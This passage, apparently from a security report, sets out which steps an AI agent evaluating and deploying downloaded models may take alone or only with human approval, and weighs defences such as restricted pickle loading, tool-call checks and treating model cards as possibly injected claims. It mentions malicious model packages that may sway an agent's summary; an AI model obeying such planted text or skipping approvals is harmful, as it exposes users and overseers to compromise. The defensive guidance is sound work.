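| Evaluate | Running more tests; rejecting the model | Testing with real customers' messages | Questions, answers, scores and number of models tried |
| Deploy | Preparing the server; taking the model offline | Starting the service; giving the model a tool or access to data; publishing anything | Who approved which checksums and permissions; every tool call |

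The agent can always take cautious steps by itself, such as rejecting a model, isolating it or taking it offline. It needs approval for steps that give the model more access or are hard to undo. TechInformed reports that the six agencies want a person to approve such actions, including sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The logs should be stored where the agent can't edit them.

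The person who approves the deployment should see the evidence itself, such as the changed template lines and the list of permissions, because something in the package may have influenced the agent's summary. In this example, the person lets the model read the company's help pages but not send email, so an employee will read each draft before sending it. This limited use fits the agencies' advice to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

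### Tested advice, reasoned advice and their costs

Only some of this advice has experimental support. The rest follows from known attacks or from ordinary security practice.

| Advice | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use PyTorch's restricted loader for pickle files | Tested: it stopped all 84 malicious models | At least one model fails to load in 15.4% of popular pickle-only repositories |
| Check each tool call before it runs | Tested, but with only one malicious command | 1.73% of legitimate calls wrongly flagged; about half a second per call |
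| Compare the template with the original | Partly tested: a text comparison reveals any change but not its purpose | 14.1% of comparable popular repositories produce different prompts; more than half have no usable original |
| Separate the evaluator from the agent | Used by Chen and colleagues, but not tested with malicious packages | More set-up |
| Keep publishing tokens away from the loader | Reasoned from the attack on the conversion service | A second program to maintain |
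| Treat the card as a set of claims | Reasoned from prompt injection in other kinds of text | The agent may miss a genuine set-up step |
| Deploy only the exact package tested | Reasoned | A new test after every change |
| Require a person's approval for risky steps | Reasoned, and recommended by the six agencies | Delays, and approvals given without reading |

Human approval takes the most time if an agent asks for it too often. Had a person spent 15 minutes reviewing each of the 1,601 methods in Chen and colleagues' study, the work would have taken about 400 hours. The researchers made the experiment practical by using a model to approve the code, but the reviewer was Claude Opus 4.8, as were the agents that wrote the code, so it may have shared their blind spots. It makes sense to let software handle routine approvals and save a person's time for the few decisions at the right stage of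 the table above.

Some restrictions may barely affect an agent's performance. When Chen and colleagues removed internet access from one team of agents, they detected no loss in performance. This is only weak evidence, because it was a single run and the agents still had a survey of earlier research, but it suggests that an agent could download what it needs at the start and then work offline.

Rejecting a legitimate model does little harm when there are good alternatives, as there are for most popular language models. It is a bigger problem in specialised fields such as speech or medical imaging, where the only suitable model may be a pickle file or need remote code. In that case the agent should stop and ask someone who can read the code, even if that adds a day to a one-hour job.
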